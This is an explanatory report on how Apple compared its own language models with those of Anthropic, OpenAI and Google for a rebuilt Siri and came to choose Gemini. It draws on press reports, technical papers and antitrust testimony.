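# How Apple Came to Choose Google's Gemini: The Search for an Outside AI Model

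## What did Apple need an AI model for, and why were its own not enough?

Siri is the voice assistant built into the iPhone, the Mac and Apple's other devices. Apple launched it in 2011, and for most of the time since, it has handled short, fixed commands such as setting an alarm or calling a contact. In June 2024 Apple promised a much more capable version, but in March 2025 it postponed the main features. That year it compared its own AI models with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to choose one for a rebuilt Siri. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple had chosen Google's Gemini, and the two companies confirmed a multi-year agreement on 12 January 2026.

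When Apple began looking for an outside AI model, it already had its own language models, a team of roughly 100 people to build them, and a plan to put them at the centre of Siri. The reason it still looked outside starts with what it wanted the new Siri to do.

### Language models and assistants

A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce and interpret language. During training, the system repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to make later predictions slightly better. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size and the memory it needs. At the common 16 bits each, 3 billion parameters take up about 6 gigabytes and 150 billion take up about 300, far more than an iPhone can hold in memory. Larger models can generally absorb more knowledge and follow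 harder instructions, but the relation is loose and outsiders can seldom check it. As 9to5Mac notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the parameter counts of their leading models. Many large models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the sub-networks process any given input, so the total count overstates the computing needed for each answer.

An assistant can use such a model in two ways. It can pass a question to a separate chatbot and show the user the reply. Apple announced an arrangement like this with OpenAI's ChatGPT in June 2024. Siri asks the user's permission, sends the question to ChatGPT and presents the answer (Apple, 2024). Alternatively, the model can do the assistant's own work of interpreting every request, finding the relevant data and deciding which app should do what. A model in this second role is the underlying model, and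 Apple was looking for one in 2025. Adding a second chatbot alongside ChatGPT would have left Siri itself much the same.

The underlying model also processes far more private material than a chatbot that gets one question at a time. When an AI request is too demanding for the device, Apple sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a server system designed to process the data without storing it or letting anyone, including Apple, see it. Outside experts can inspect its software.

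### The promises of June 2024

Apple presented the new Siri on 10 June 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI features in its operating systems. One promised feature would let Siri use what was on the screen to interpret requests. If a friend texted a new address, the user could say "Add this address to his contact card", and the model would have to work out from the screen what "this" and "his" referred to.

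Apple also promised hundreds of new actions within and across its own and other developers' apps. Apps offer these actions to Siri through a framework called App Intents. To carry out a request such as "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia", the model must pick the right action out of hundreds and supply the details (which photos, which Malia) in the exact form the app accepts. A small error here matters more than a badly worded sentence in a chatbot's reply, because filling in the wrong recipient could send someone's photos to a stranger.

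Using personal context was probably the hardest promise to keep. Siri would draw on a "semantic index", a store on the device that makes messages, emails and other personal data searchable by meaning. Apple's example was the question "When is Mom's flight landing?" John Gruber, who writes the Apple commentary site Daring Fireball, breaks this request into steps in *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features* (2025). Siri has long been able to identify "Mom". It would now also have to find the flight in her messages, pick the current trip rather than one from 2019, look up the flight's live status, and get all of this right every time. Each step adds a chance of error. If four independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, the final answer is right only about 81% of the time.

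Apple's real figures were no better. Robby Walker, who then ran Siri, told staff in March 2025 that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a Bloomberg report on the leaked meeting, quoted in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025). Earlier that month, Apple had given Gruber a statement on the personalised features: "It's going to take us longer than we thought". It expected to deliver them "in the coming year" and gave no cause for the delay. Apple (2026) eventually introduced Siri AI, an assistant with personal context and onscreen awareness, on 8 June 2026, two years after the first announcement.

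### What went wrong with the first rebuild

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, gave the company's explanation in a June 2025 interview, recounted in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025). Apple had planned two versions of the new Siri design. The first, V1, was working shortly before the June 2024 conference, and Apple expected to ship it by December, or by spring at the latest. Engineers spent months improving it but found that its limitations kept it below the quality customers expected. In spring 2025 Apple moved to V2, which Federighi described as an extension of V1 and not a fresh start. He said V1 was "sort of half" of the new design, and V2 would spread it across the whole of Siri. iClarified reports that in August Federighi told staff the abandoned plan was a "hybrid architecture" that merged the existing Siri with language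 models.

Bloomberg's sources had already described the same fault in May. *Why Apple Still Hasn't Cracked AI* (2025), a feature by Mark Gurman and Drake Bennett, reported that Apple had split Siri in half, with old code for tasks like setting alarms and new code for requests that drew on personal data. Employees said that individual features looked good, but the system broke down once engineers merged the code and tested the pieces together. According to the feature, Federighi was shocked to find that many of the advertised features, including finding a driver's licence number by voice, did not work on a test version running on his own phone. Federighi has since confirmed the split design himself, but the story about his phone still comes only from unnamed executives.

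Wayne Ma of The Information traced the trouble further back, to indecision about the models. The Siri team first considered building two, "Mini Mouse" on the phone for simple tasks and "Mighty Mouse" in the cloud for complex ones. Its leaders then preferred one large cloud model for everything, and further changes of direction followed. In a passage that 9to5Mac quotes, more than half a dozen former employees of the AI group blamed poor leadership and singled out Walker for lacking ambition.

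Ma and Apple disagree about whether the new Siri worked when Apple showed it in June 2024. Members of the Siri team had never seen working versions of the most impressive features, according to a summary of Ma's article in *How Apple Fumbled Siri's AI Makeover* (2025). Federighi replied that the new Siri "was not vaporware", according to the headline of heise online's *Apple software boss*. Gruber, who attended the press briefings that month, recalled in *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino*, excerpted on downes.ca, that Apple staff demonstrated other AI features live but none of the personalised Siri ones. These accounts can all be true only if Apple had a prototype that much of the Siri team never saw and that Apple did not trust enough to show journalists.

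Federighi attributed V1's failure to the joining of two systems, not to the language model. Apple could in principle fix this by extending its own model to all of Siri, which is how it first approached V2. But this made the model more important, because every request in a single system would depend on it. Under the split design, a weak model affected only the new features, since older code still handled tasks such as setting alarms. V1's failure therefore does not show that Apple's models were too weak, but it does explain why their quality became a pressing concern in the spring of 2025.

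### Apple's own models in 2025

Apple's own models are called the Apple Foundation Models, or AFM. Its technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (July 2025) describes two of them. The smaller one runs on the device and has about 3 billion parameters, which Apple compresses to 2 bits each. That works out to less than a gigabyte. For the last tenth of this model's training, Apple used distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case a larger Apple model.

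The larger model runs on Private Cloud Compute and is a mixture of experts. Apple divided it into several smaller networks, called tracks, which run in parallel and exchange results only at the start and end of each block of layers. With four layers per block, this design needs 87.5% less coordination than the standard method of spreading a model over several chips. Apple trained the model on 13.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 8,192 of Google's TPU chips.

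Apple wrote that both models matched or surpassed "comparably sized open baselines", meaning freely available models of similar size. That is little evidence that they were good enough for Siri, because they were competing for the job with much stronger commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Bloomberg reported that the server model had 150 billion parameters, a figure that MacStories' *Trying to Make Sense of the Rumored, Gemini-Powered Siri Overhaul* welcomed but called unofficial.

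Inside Apple, opinions of its own models were more favourable than its later choice of Gemini suggests. In June 2025 MacRumors relayed a Bloomberg report that Apple was testing models with 3, 7, 33 and 150 billion parameters, and that the largest approached the quality of recent ChatGPT releases on internal benchmarks. In May, some executives had reportedly called a chatbot version of Siri "on par" with those releases. The June report also mentioned worries about hallucination, the tendency of a model to state false things fluently. Users learn to tolerate this in a general chatbot, but it is close to disqualifying in an assistant that tells someone when to be at the airport, so a model could come near ChatGPT on a benchmark and still be unsuitable for Siri.

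A limited chip budget may explain part of the gap. According to MacRumors (2025), The New York Times reported that Apple's AI chief, John Giannandrea, asked for more AI chips in early 2023. Chief executive Tim Cook approved a doubling of the chip budget, but finance chief Luca Maestri then cut the increase to less than half. Apple's data centres at the time held about 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, and these were more than five years old. Microsoft, Google and Meta were buying hundreds of thousands. Apple's team had to negotiate for computing power from Google and Amazon. An Apple spokeswoman responded that the company had met the request over time, according to Laptop Mag's *Inside Apple's AI struggles*, but did not say how long that took. Apple's technical report confirms that the company used Google's chips, though a company may rent chips for reasons other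 than a shortage.

### Siri changes hands

On 20 March 2025 Bloomberg reported that Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to deliver products and was taking Siri away from him. Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Shuffles AI Executive Ranks in Bid to Turn Around Siri* reproduces the story. Giannandrea had run search and AI at Google before Apple hired him in 2018. Siri went to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset and had criticised the assistant inside the company for years. He would report to Federighi. Apple told its employees of the transfer the same day, so that part is certain, but the claim that Cook had lost confidence comes from unnamed people. They also said that the change had been in preparation for months, since before Apple announced the delay.

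A month later Giannandrea lost the robotics team too, but he kept the group that built the underlying models and would have more time for them, as Gurman (2025) reported in *Apple to strip secret robotics unit from AI chief*. Until March he had been responsible for both Siri and the models it relied on. Afterwards Rockwell and Federighi had to deliver Siri while Giannandrea's staff made its most important part, so they had less reason to prefer Apple's models if they could find better ones. Ma reported that Federighi soon let engineers use other developers' open-source models, ending a rule that had confined them to Apple's own. Rockwell and Federighi also started the evaluation of outside commercial models, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in iDownloadBlog's *OpenAI or Anthropic could rescue Siri, proving Apple's incompetence in AI*.

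### The in-house candidate

Apple kept developing its own models while it talked to other companies. Bloomberg disclosed the talks with Anthropic and OpenAI on 30 June 2025, in a story that the South China Morning Post carried as *Apple eyes AI boost with Anthropic or OpenAI*. The story also described a competing project, which staff called "LLM Siri", that used Apple's own models and remained in active development. Apple's executives had by then tested the outside models and reportedly judged Anthropic's the most promising, but the company had made no final decision.

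According to a longer quotation in MacDailyNews' *In major reversal, Apple explores using Anthropic or OpenAI to power Siri* (2025), Apple had already approved a multibillion-dollar budget for running its own models in the cloud in 2026. The sum suggests that Apple was not keeping the in-house plan only as leverage in negotiations. The evidence is not conclusive, because Apple had asked Anthropic and OpenAI for versions of their models that could run on its own infrastructure, so it could have used money for servers whichever model it chose.

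By August, the Siri built on Apple's own models was code-named Linwood, and the one built on outside technology was code-named Glenwood. Rockwell, who would recommend one of them, oversaw both, according to AppleInsider. 9to5Mac (2025), citing Gurman, reported that Apple had also begun testing its own trillion-parameter model, nearly seven times the size of the one on its servers. The tests suggest that Apple had not yet decided to buy a model, though it may have wanted its own for later even if it had.

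Federighi's remarks to staff that month are harder to interpret. He told them that the "end-to-end revamp of Siri" "has given us the results we needed" and would allow a bigger upgrade than the one announced. He was talking about Siri's design, which could accommodate either company's model, and in the quoted remarks he did not say whose model had produced the results. AppleInsider took the remarks as praise for Linwood.

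### The departures

Between June and September 2025, at least seven people left Apple's models team, four of them for Meta, which was hiring for a new "superintelligence" group. Bloomberg was the source of the news each time. Gurman's *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta's hiring spree* (2025) reported the departure of the team's head, and MacRumors' *Meta Poaches Two More Apple AI Executives* (2025), The Japan Times (2025) and Storyboard18's *Apple's lead AI researcher for robotics joins Meta in latest exit* reported the later ones.

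| Name | Work at Apple | Date | New employer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Gunter | Senior language model researcher | Left in June | Meta | MacRumors |
| Ruoming Pang | Head of the models team | Reported 7 July | Meta | Gurman |
| Mark Lee | Researcher, Pang's first hire | Reported 17 July | Meta | MacRumors |
| Bowen Zhang | Researcher on models that combine text and images | Left 25 July | Meta | The Japan Times |
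| John Peebles | Member of the models team | Reported in September | OpenAI | Storyboard18 |
| Nan Du | Member of the models team | Reported in September | OpenAI | Storyboard18 |
| Zhao Meng | Member of the models team | Reported in September | Anthropic | Storyboard18 |

Gurman first put Pang's offer at tens of millions of dollars a year. Later reports valued the package at more than $200 million in total, and the two figures are compatible if the package covers several years. Meta was offering other engineers $10 million to $40 million a year, while Apple typically paid half the market rate or less, according to Maginative's *Apple Considers Powering Siri with AI from OpenAI or Anthropic*. MacTech (2025) reports that Apple responded by raising the models team's pay only slightly. It also had to make counteroffers to the engineers behind MLX, its open-source machine learning software, who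 had threatened to leave together.

The departures can hardly have started Apple's search for an outside model. By 30 June, when only Gunter among the seven had left, Apple had completed several rounds of tests and was discussing fees with Anthropic. There is better evidence that the search drove people out. Gurman wrote on 7 July that the talks had soured morale on the team in recent weeks, and that some members felt Apple was making them scapegoats for its slow progress, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp*. But in the same week Meta was also hiring from OpenAI and Anthropic, where staff had no reason to fear that their work would be replaced by a rival's model. Money on that scale would probably have drawn some of Apple's researchers away in any case.

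The losses may still have contributed to Apple's choice of an outside model. The team lost roughly 10 members, according to a Bloomberg count reposted in Briefly's *Apple's lead AI researcher for robotics heads to Meta*. That is perhaps a tenth of the group, but it included the chief and one of the most senior researchers, and they left while Linwood was competing with Glenwood. Zhifeng Chen took over from Pang and had to introduce a new layer of managers during the contest. Ke Yang, who led the work on web search for Siri, also left for Meta in October, weeks after taking the post, according to Bloomberg's *Apple's Head of ChatGPT-Like AI Search Effort to Leave for Meta* (2025). No source has reported that Apple's executives chose an outside model because of these exits.

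### How far to trust the record

Company statements (press releases, technical papers, on-the-record interviews) are good evidence of what a company was willing to commit to on a given date. They are much weaker evidence of motives and of anything embarrassing. Apple gave no reason for the delay in its March 2025 statement, and Federighi gave one only three months later, after a version of it had appeared in the press.

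The sworn testimony comes from the US antitrust case over Google's search business. Executives testified under penalty of perjury, which gave them a strong reason not to lie. But witnesses did not have to volunteer information, and the lawyers were asking about search, with Siri a side issue.

Nearly everything known about the tests, the fees and the rivalries inside Apple comes from people who spoke anonymously, most of them to Gurman. The South China Morning Post, MacDailyNews, 9to5Mac, iDownloadBlog, Maginative and The Decoder, in *Apple weighs abandoning its own AI for Siri*, all relied on the same Bloomberg story to cover the talks with Anthropic and OpenAI, so their six articles count as one piece of evidence. Repeating a report can also introduce errors. Fortune (2025) wrote in December that Pang "took about 100 engineers with him" to Meta, but Bloomberg had reported a team of roughly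 100, of whom about 10 had left.

The Information and The New York Times had their own sources, so their agreement with Bloomberg carries some weight. Gurman also has a good record on claims that can be checked, such as the split design of Siri and its transfer to Rockwell. But hundreds of employees could see those things. Only a handful of people would have known the results of a confidential test or the fee a supplier had asked for, and some of them had an interest in how the negotiations turned out.

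## Which outside AI companies had Apple dealt with before mid-2025?

Apple had been negotiating with AI companies for more than a year when its talks with Anthropic and OpenAI about Siri became public on 30 June 2025. Most of the earlier contacts were not about the model inside Siri. News reports often described them all as deals to "power" the iPhone, but they differed widely in what the outside company would do and who would pay whom.

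Companies that supply an optional chatbot or a search engine on Apple's devices have a reason to pay Apple. A chatbot supplier, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, gains users, some of whom may buy a subscription. A search provider in Safari, Apple's web browser, receives the queries people type into the address bar and can earn money from ads beside the results. Google is the extreme case, paying an estimated $20 billion a year to be the default.

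With an underlying model for Siri, Apple pays the maker instead, because users may never learn who made the model and it brings the maker few customers. Such a model is also harder to replace. Apple can list a second chatbot or search engine beside the first, but putting a new model under Siri means retesting everything the assistant does.

Apple Intelligence ran mostly on Apple's own models, although the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes Apple as integrating ChatGPT "to power Apple Intelligence".

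### The contest of 2024

Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that Apple was negotiating with Google to build Gemini into the iPhone and had also talked to OpenAI. Executives confirmed this under oath a year later, in the antitrust case against Google. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and he heard evidence on remedies in April and May 2025. The Justice Department and a group of states feared that Google would pay to put Gemini on phones, as it had done with search, so their lawyers questioned executives about AI deals and entered documents from the negotiations into evidence.

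The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) gives the fullest account of Apple's talks with Google. In early 2024, each company proposed terms for adding Gemini to Apple Intelligence. By April they were discussing a term sheet (a summary of a contract's main conditions) that included Gemini as the default. Apple asked for a percentage of Gemini's revenue. Google offered a percentage of net revenue (the amount left after deductions) and a share of subscription income that would shrink over time. Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai, the two companies' chief executives, discussed the deal in a couple of calls that year while their staff worked on the details.

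The public version omits the percentages, and it is one side's argument, written to show that Google was paying for Gemini's distribution. But on these points it cites term sheets and testimony from Google's own executives, so the outline is probably accurate. The calls between Cook and Pichai concerned the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, so the contest was at least mainly about a chatbot option, a role ChatGPT later filled.

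Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified on 7 May 2025 that Apple had held a "bake-off" with Google before it chose ChatGPT. He said Google's term sheet "had a lot of things Apple wouldn't agree to" and that Apple had not agreed to those things with OpenAI either. *Apple Hits Google's Battleship*, by the technology blogger Siegler, reproduces the quotation from Bloomberg's court report.

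Cue did not name the terms in the passages Bloomberg quoted, and Siegler wondered what they were. The Justice Department's filing shows that Apple and Google bargained over default status and how to divide revenue, which narrows the possibilities somewhat, but it does not identify which of Google's proposals Apple refused.

Google's contract with Samsung suggests what Google wanted from a phone maker. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the three-year agreement took effect in January 2025. To earn money on a new phone, Samsung has to preinstall the Gemini app and make Gemini the assistant that opens when the user holds down the side button or says "Hey Google". Google then pays a bounty for each activated phone, a share of advertising and subscription revenue, and monthly sums that depend partly on how much people use Gemini. On an iPhone, the same conditions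 would replace Siri with Gemini, and it is hard to imagine Apple accepting them.

Google may never have asked Apple for exclusivity. Its contract with Samsung leaves Samsung free to work with other AI services. But the talks with Apple took place in early 2024, when Google's plans were more restrictive. In its post-trial brief, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) wrote that Google had at first sought preinstallation, placement and exclusivity for the Gemini app. In June 2024 Google recognised that adding Gemini to its existing search contracts might invite a legal challenge, and turned to separate agreements instead. A demand for exclusivity would fit Cue's description, but there is no direct evidence that Google made one to Apple.

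OpenAI was in a weaker position to make demands. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that Android phone makers wanted "significantly more money" from OpenAI and told the company it could not compete on any other grounds. OpenAI described being locked out of phones by Google as an "existential fear". According to the U.S. Department of Justice, OpenAI made its deal with Apple after concluding that it had no hope of meaningful distribution on Android. The public version of the department's brief redacts the words that characterise the deal. They may well describe terms that favoured Apple, since the lawyers were using the deal to show how few choices OpenAI had, but that is a guess.

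Apple announced the ChatGPT arrangement in June 2024 and began integrating it into its devices in December, in exchange for revenue-share payments, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In August 2024, Apple and Google agreed to bring Google Lens, which searches the web from a photograph, to Apple's devices. Google pays Apple a share of the revenue when users click on advertisements in the results. Apple was therefore open to revenue sharing and to working with Google, and it seems to have objected to particular conditions for Gemini.

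If Cue's account is right, Google had already lost one contest over contract terms before Apple began looking for a new Siri model. Apple wanted to keep receiving search payments from Google, and evidence of real competition between AI firms helped its case. But Cue was under oath, and the documents confirm that Apple and Google had exchanged terms.

Contract terms may not have been the only reason. ChatGPT was much better known than Gemini. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini. A well-known name helps a chatbot that people choose to use much more than it helps a model they never see. The quality of the models may also have mattered, though Sissie Hsiao, who ran the Gemini app, testified in 2025 that no model ever shows a significant lead over the others. If models are that close, a buyer can reject one over its contract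 terms without giving up much quality.

Google could lose in 2024 because of its terms and still be an acceptable supplier of a model for Siri in 2025. Default placement and a split of subscription income are worth fighting over when a supplier wants to reach Apple's customers, but they matter far less when Apple buys a component and doesn't show customers the supplier's name.

### Gemini as a second chatbot

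On 10 June 2024, the day Apple announced the ChatGPT arrangement, Federighi said that Apple eventually wanted to let users choose among outside models, and mentioned Google's Gemini as a possible addition. He was describing an intention to offer more chatbot options, with no date or contract.

Apple acted on the idea eight months later, approaching Google on 5 February 2025 to reopen discussions, according to depositions cited by the U.S. Department of Justice. Key people from both companies met that day, and by 7 February the companies were holding weekly technical meetings. Apple wanted to move quickly so the integration would be ready for its devices that autumn.

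Pichai testified on 30 April that Cook had told him Apple planned to add other AI providers that year, and that Pichai hoped to sign an agreement by the middle of 2025. Most of the evidence points to a second chatbot beside ChatGPT. Cook's remark was about adding to the providers Apple already offered, and Nick Fox, the head of Google Search, testified that Google was interested in an integration like OpenAI's. The plaintiffs' summary also calls the deal a distribution agreement, which would put a product in front of users, though its phrase "to power Apple intelligence" suggests an underlying model.

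The dates also fit this reading. Apple approached Google a month before it postponed Siri's main features and six weeks before it handed Siri to Rockwell, who started evaluating outside models with Federighi. Only an internal Google slide deck on the negotiations complicates this reading, because it covered both distribution of the Gemini app and a "deeper" integration. The filing does not explain what "deeper" meant, so Google may already have hoped for a larger role.

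Cue confirmed in May that the discussions were continuing, but mid-2025 passed without an announcement. The talks were still useful to Google because its engineers had been meeting Apple's for months when Apple was testing models for Siri, even if they had met to design something else.

### Search providers for Safari

Cue's testimony received most attention for his disclosure that Apple was "actively looking at" rebuilding Safari around AI search, and that searches in the browser had fallen in April 2025 for the first time in 22 years. Cue attributed the fall to people using AI services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. Google disputed the implication and, according to TechSpot, said that total queries from Apple's devices were still increasing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 7.5% of its market value after the testimony, MLex reported.

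Apple's interest in a company for Safari is weak evidence that it considered the same company for Siri. In AI search, as Cue explained to the court, a search index first finds the most relevant pages, perhaps the top ten, and a language model then uses them to write an answer. A company can be good at AI search without having a model suited to Siri, which must also choose the right action in the right app. It can also have an excellent model but a poor index.

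Apple's Eddy Cue said AI search from OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic would eventually replace ordinary search engines. "We will add them to the list", he said, but "they probably won't be the default", as Bloomberg reported in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Eddy Cue, on the Stand in U.S. v. Google Trial*. Apple expected to add them over the coming year. Their search features were so far "just not good enough", according to Courthouse News' *Apple exec testifies AI may replace iPhones in 10 years* (2025).

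A place on the list would have been a modest gain, because Microsoft's Bing already had one. *An Apple exec's words took a bite out of Google* (Oreskovic, 2025), published in Fortune, raised the prospect that Apple might soon replace Google as the default, though Cue had not gone that far.

Accounts also differ on how many companies Apple had talked to. The Bloomberg passages mention "some discussions" with Perplexity only. TechSpot reported discussions with OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic, but it may have combined the companies Cue expected to add with the one Apple had spoken to. Siegler understood that Apple had also looked at Gemini, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI. Apple could have looked at these products without negotiating, so the evidence of talks about Safari is firm only for Perplexity. Siegler also mentioned reports of a possible partnership with Anthropic on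 a coding tool, which would have been separate from Safari and Siri.

Gruber noted on Daring Fireball that the testimony served Apple's interests. If AI was already drawing people away from web search, the judge had less reason to forbid Google's payments. Gruber still believed that Cue was telling the truth. Even if Cue was, Apple had a motive to publicise its interest in AI search, and perhaps to make it sound more advanced than it was.

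### A partner for China and companies to buy

Apple needed a separate partner in mainland China, where generative AI services for the public require government approval and neither OpenAI nor Google offers its chatbot. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and chosen Alibaba to provide AI for iPhones sold there. The Alibaba talks went further than the Gemini talks, since one of the parties had publicly confirmed the choice, but Apple Intelligence had not launched in mainland China by the middle of the year. The choice is weak evidence about the contest for Siri elsewhere, because China's rules excluded the American candidates from the start.

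Apple also considered buying an AI company. Bloomberg reported on 20 June 2025 that Apple executives had held early internal discussions about a bid for Perplexity but had not raised it with Perplexity's management. In August The Information reported that executives had also discussed buying Mistral, a French developer of language models, and that Cue was the strongest supporter of an acquisition. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither described an offer.

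The two purchases would have met different needs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Perplexity adapts models that companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have already trained. It does not train its own from scratch, so buying it would have given Apple a search product and the people who built it, but no foundation for Siri that Apple could not have obtained elsewhere. Mistral trains its own models, so it could have supplied or strengthened the underlying model.

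Price was an obstacle in either case. Investors had valued Perplexity at 1 billion dollars in spring 2024 and at 9 billion by December. Apple's largest acquisition was still Beats, the headphone maker it had bought for 3 billion in 2014.

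## How did Apple compare the candidates, and which did best?

Apple has never published the tests it used to compare AI models for Siri. The main record of them is a few Bloomberg stories that Mark Gurman wrote between 30 June and 5 November 2025. He reported that Apple's executives preferred Anthropic's Claude in June and still thought it was better when they chose Gemini. In January 2026, however, Apple and Google said that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" for Apple's models.

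### The first tests

By late June Apple had completed several rounds of testing. Mike Rockwell, the new head of Siri, had asked his team to test whether Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini handled basic requests better than Apple's own models, according to Apple World Today's *Apple may partner with OpenAI or Anthropic*. Rockwell and other executives concluded that Anthropic's technology was the "most promising for Siri's needs", according to Bloomberg's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025), as quoted by the software developer Manton Reece (2025). Adrian Perica, Apple's head of corporate development, then began talks with Anthropic.

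"Most promising" is a forecast of how well Claude would suit Siri, and is less precise than a test score. The executives may have considered not only how many answers Claude got right, but also how fast it was or how easily Anthropic could adapt it.

Apple probably reached its June verdict using models much like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI sold to everyone, because the two companies were still preparing the versions Apple had requested for tests on its own servers. Apple could have tried Gemini the same way without approaching Google about Siri. That would explain why The Decoder lists Gemini among the models Apple tested, although Bloomberg reported talks only with Anthropic and OpenAI. Gemini evidently finished behind Claude, but nobody has reported whether it came second or third.

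In June 2025 Anthropic's newest models were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both about a month old. Google's strongest was Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had GPT-4o and o3, a slower model for hard reasoning, and it released GPT-5 in August. Observers had long considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the best, according to TidBITS's *Apple Turns to Google's Gemini to Power Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2026), so Apple's preference for Claude was unsurprising. However, Gruber (2025), who had tried all three companies' apps, found none significantly better than the others and put Siri at least two generations behind. The three companies have since replaced all of these models, so Apple's results don't show which company's model is best now.

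### Google joins and two Siris compete

On 22 August Gurman reported that Apple had recently approached Google about a custom model as the foundation for the new Siri. Google had already begun training one that could run on Apple's servers, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Explores Using Google Gemini AI to Power Revamped Siri* (2025). Training a very large model from scratch takes months, so Google was probably adapting a Gemini model it already had.

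According to Android Authority's summary of the report, Anthropic had been the favourite, but its financial demands led Apple to widen the search. Google therefore seems to have entered the contest because Claude was expensive. The August coverage contains no sign that Apple had repeated its tests and found Gemini ahead.

Gurman also reported on the contest between two versions of Siri: Linwood, built on Apple's own models, and Glenwood, built on outside technology. He called it a "bake-off", and 9to5Mac quotes the passage in *Apple considers Google Gemini to power next-gen Siri, internal AI 'bake-off' underway*. Siegler, in *Apple's Great AI Bake Off*, pointed out that Apple seemed to be holding two contests at once, one between its own models and outside ones, and another among the outside ones.

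A win for Glenwood or Linwood would not by itself have shown which model was stronger. Besides a model, an assistant includes the software that finds personal data, passes it to the model, carries out the action and recovers when something fails. Glenwood could have won because its surrounding software was better, or lost because a good outside model took too long to answer. To compare the models alone, engineers can give each one the same request, instructions and list of app actions, and check which one picks the right action.

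No source has reported how Linwood and Glenwood scored, but Apple's choice of Gemini implies that its own models fell short for at least part of the work. Bloomberg reported on 5 November, in a passage Gruber quotes, that Apple hoped to use Gemini only until its own models were powerful enough. Size was probably not the problem, because Apple had been testing its own trillion-parameter model since the summer and the Gemini model it chose reportedly had 1.2 trillion parameters. If both figures are right, Apple's model was either less capable for its size or unlikely to be ready in time.

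Google already had a working assistant of the kind Apple wanted, an advantage that a test of models alone would have missed. By the launch of Google's Pixel 10 phone in August 2025, Gemini could do much of what Apple had promised for Siri, according to Engadget's *Apple is reportedly considering using Gemini to power the new Siri*. Google's engineers had therefore faced some of the same problems, such as acting on personal data inside apps. It is not known whether Apple counted this in Google's favor.

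### World Knowledge Answers

In August, a final decision was supposedly weeks away, as Cult of Mac relayed, but the news on 3 September was of a further test. Apple and Google had formally agreed that week that Apple would evaluate a Google-developed model, according to the Bloomberg story quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple plans to launch its own AI-powered web search tool for Siri* (2025). The agreement did not commit Apple to using the model.

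9to5Mac's *Google closer to powering new Siri and Apple's AI search tool* reported that Apple was still testing its own models and those of OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Google's. Cult of Mac's *Apple preps AI search engine to take on OpenAI and Perplexity* mentioned only Apple's and Anthropic's as the other candidates, so it is unclear how seriously Apple was still considering OpenAI.

The same Bloomberg story described a feature that Apple called World Knowledge Answers and some executives called an "answer engine". Siri would answer general questions by searching the web and writing a response, with photos, video and local places where they helped. Until then Siri had relied on ChatGPT for many such questions. Apple planned to release the feature in spring 2026 and had discussed adding it later to Safari and to Spotlight, the search tool on the iPhone's home screen, according to Bloomberg's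 *Apple Planning AI Web Search Tool for Siri to Rival OpenAI* (2025). Apple had also stopped considering a purchase of Perplexity.

World Knowledge Answers changed what Apple needed from a model. The features Apple had promised in 2024 mostly involved the user's own data and apps. A web answer engine also has to summarize several unfamiliar pages, some of them wrong or out of date, in a few reliable sentences.

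### Three jobs for a model

According to AppleInsider's *Apple to upgrade Siri with web search powered by Apple Intelligence*, the new Siri would have three main components: a planner that decides how to handle a request, a search operator that finds the information, and a summariser that turns it into an answer.

Suppose someone asks Siri, "Which museum near my hotel in Lisbon is open late on Thursday? Send the address to Priya." The table shows how the three components might divide the request and which company's model was reportedly meant for each job.

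| Job | Work on the example request | Model in September, per AppleInsider | Model in November, per the report Gruber quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Decide to find the hotel booking first, then search for museums, then send a message | Apple's | Google's |
| Search operator | Find the booking in the user's email and the museums' opening hours on the web | Apple's | Not specified |
| Summariser | Compare the pages found and state which museum is open and where it is | Google's | Google's |

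Each job requires a different strength. The planner may write only a few lines, but it has to name the right app actions in the right order, because an early mistake affects every later step. If it skips the hotel booking, Siri could recommend a museum across Lisbon from the hotel. The search operator has to work quickly without missing anything important, and in this example it handles private email. The summariser reads far more text than the planner and has to notice that one page gives winter opening hours and another gives summer ones.

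A model can be good at one of these jobs and mediocre at another. According to a post in the forum thread *New Version of Siri to 'Lean' on Google Gemini*, The Information reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4 had beaten the newer GPT-5 on some tasks in Microsoft's Office programs. A forum post is a weak source for the details, but language models commonly have different strengths because developers train them on different data and for different uses.

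This could affect a choice between two suppliers. As an invented example, suppose that model A plans correctly 95% of the time and summarises correctly 85% of the time, while model B's rates are 88% and 95%. For a request that needs only a plan, such as sending a photo to a friend, A is better. For a request that needs both steps, B is better, succeeding about 84% of the time to A's 81%, if errors in the two steps are independent. Using A to plan and B to summarise would do best, at about 90%, but Apple would then have to pay two suppliers and run two large models.

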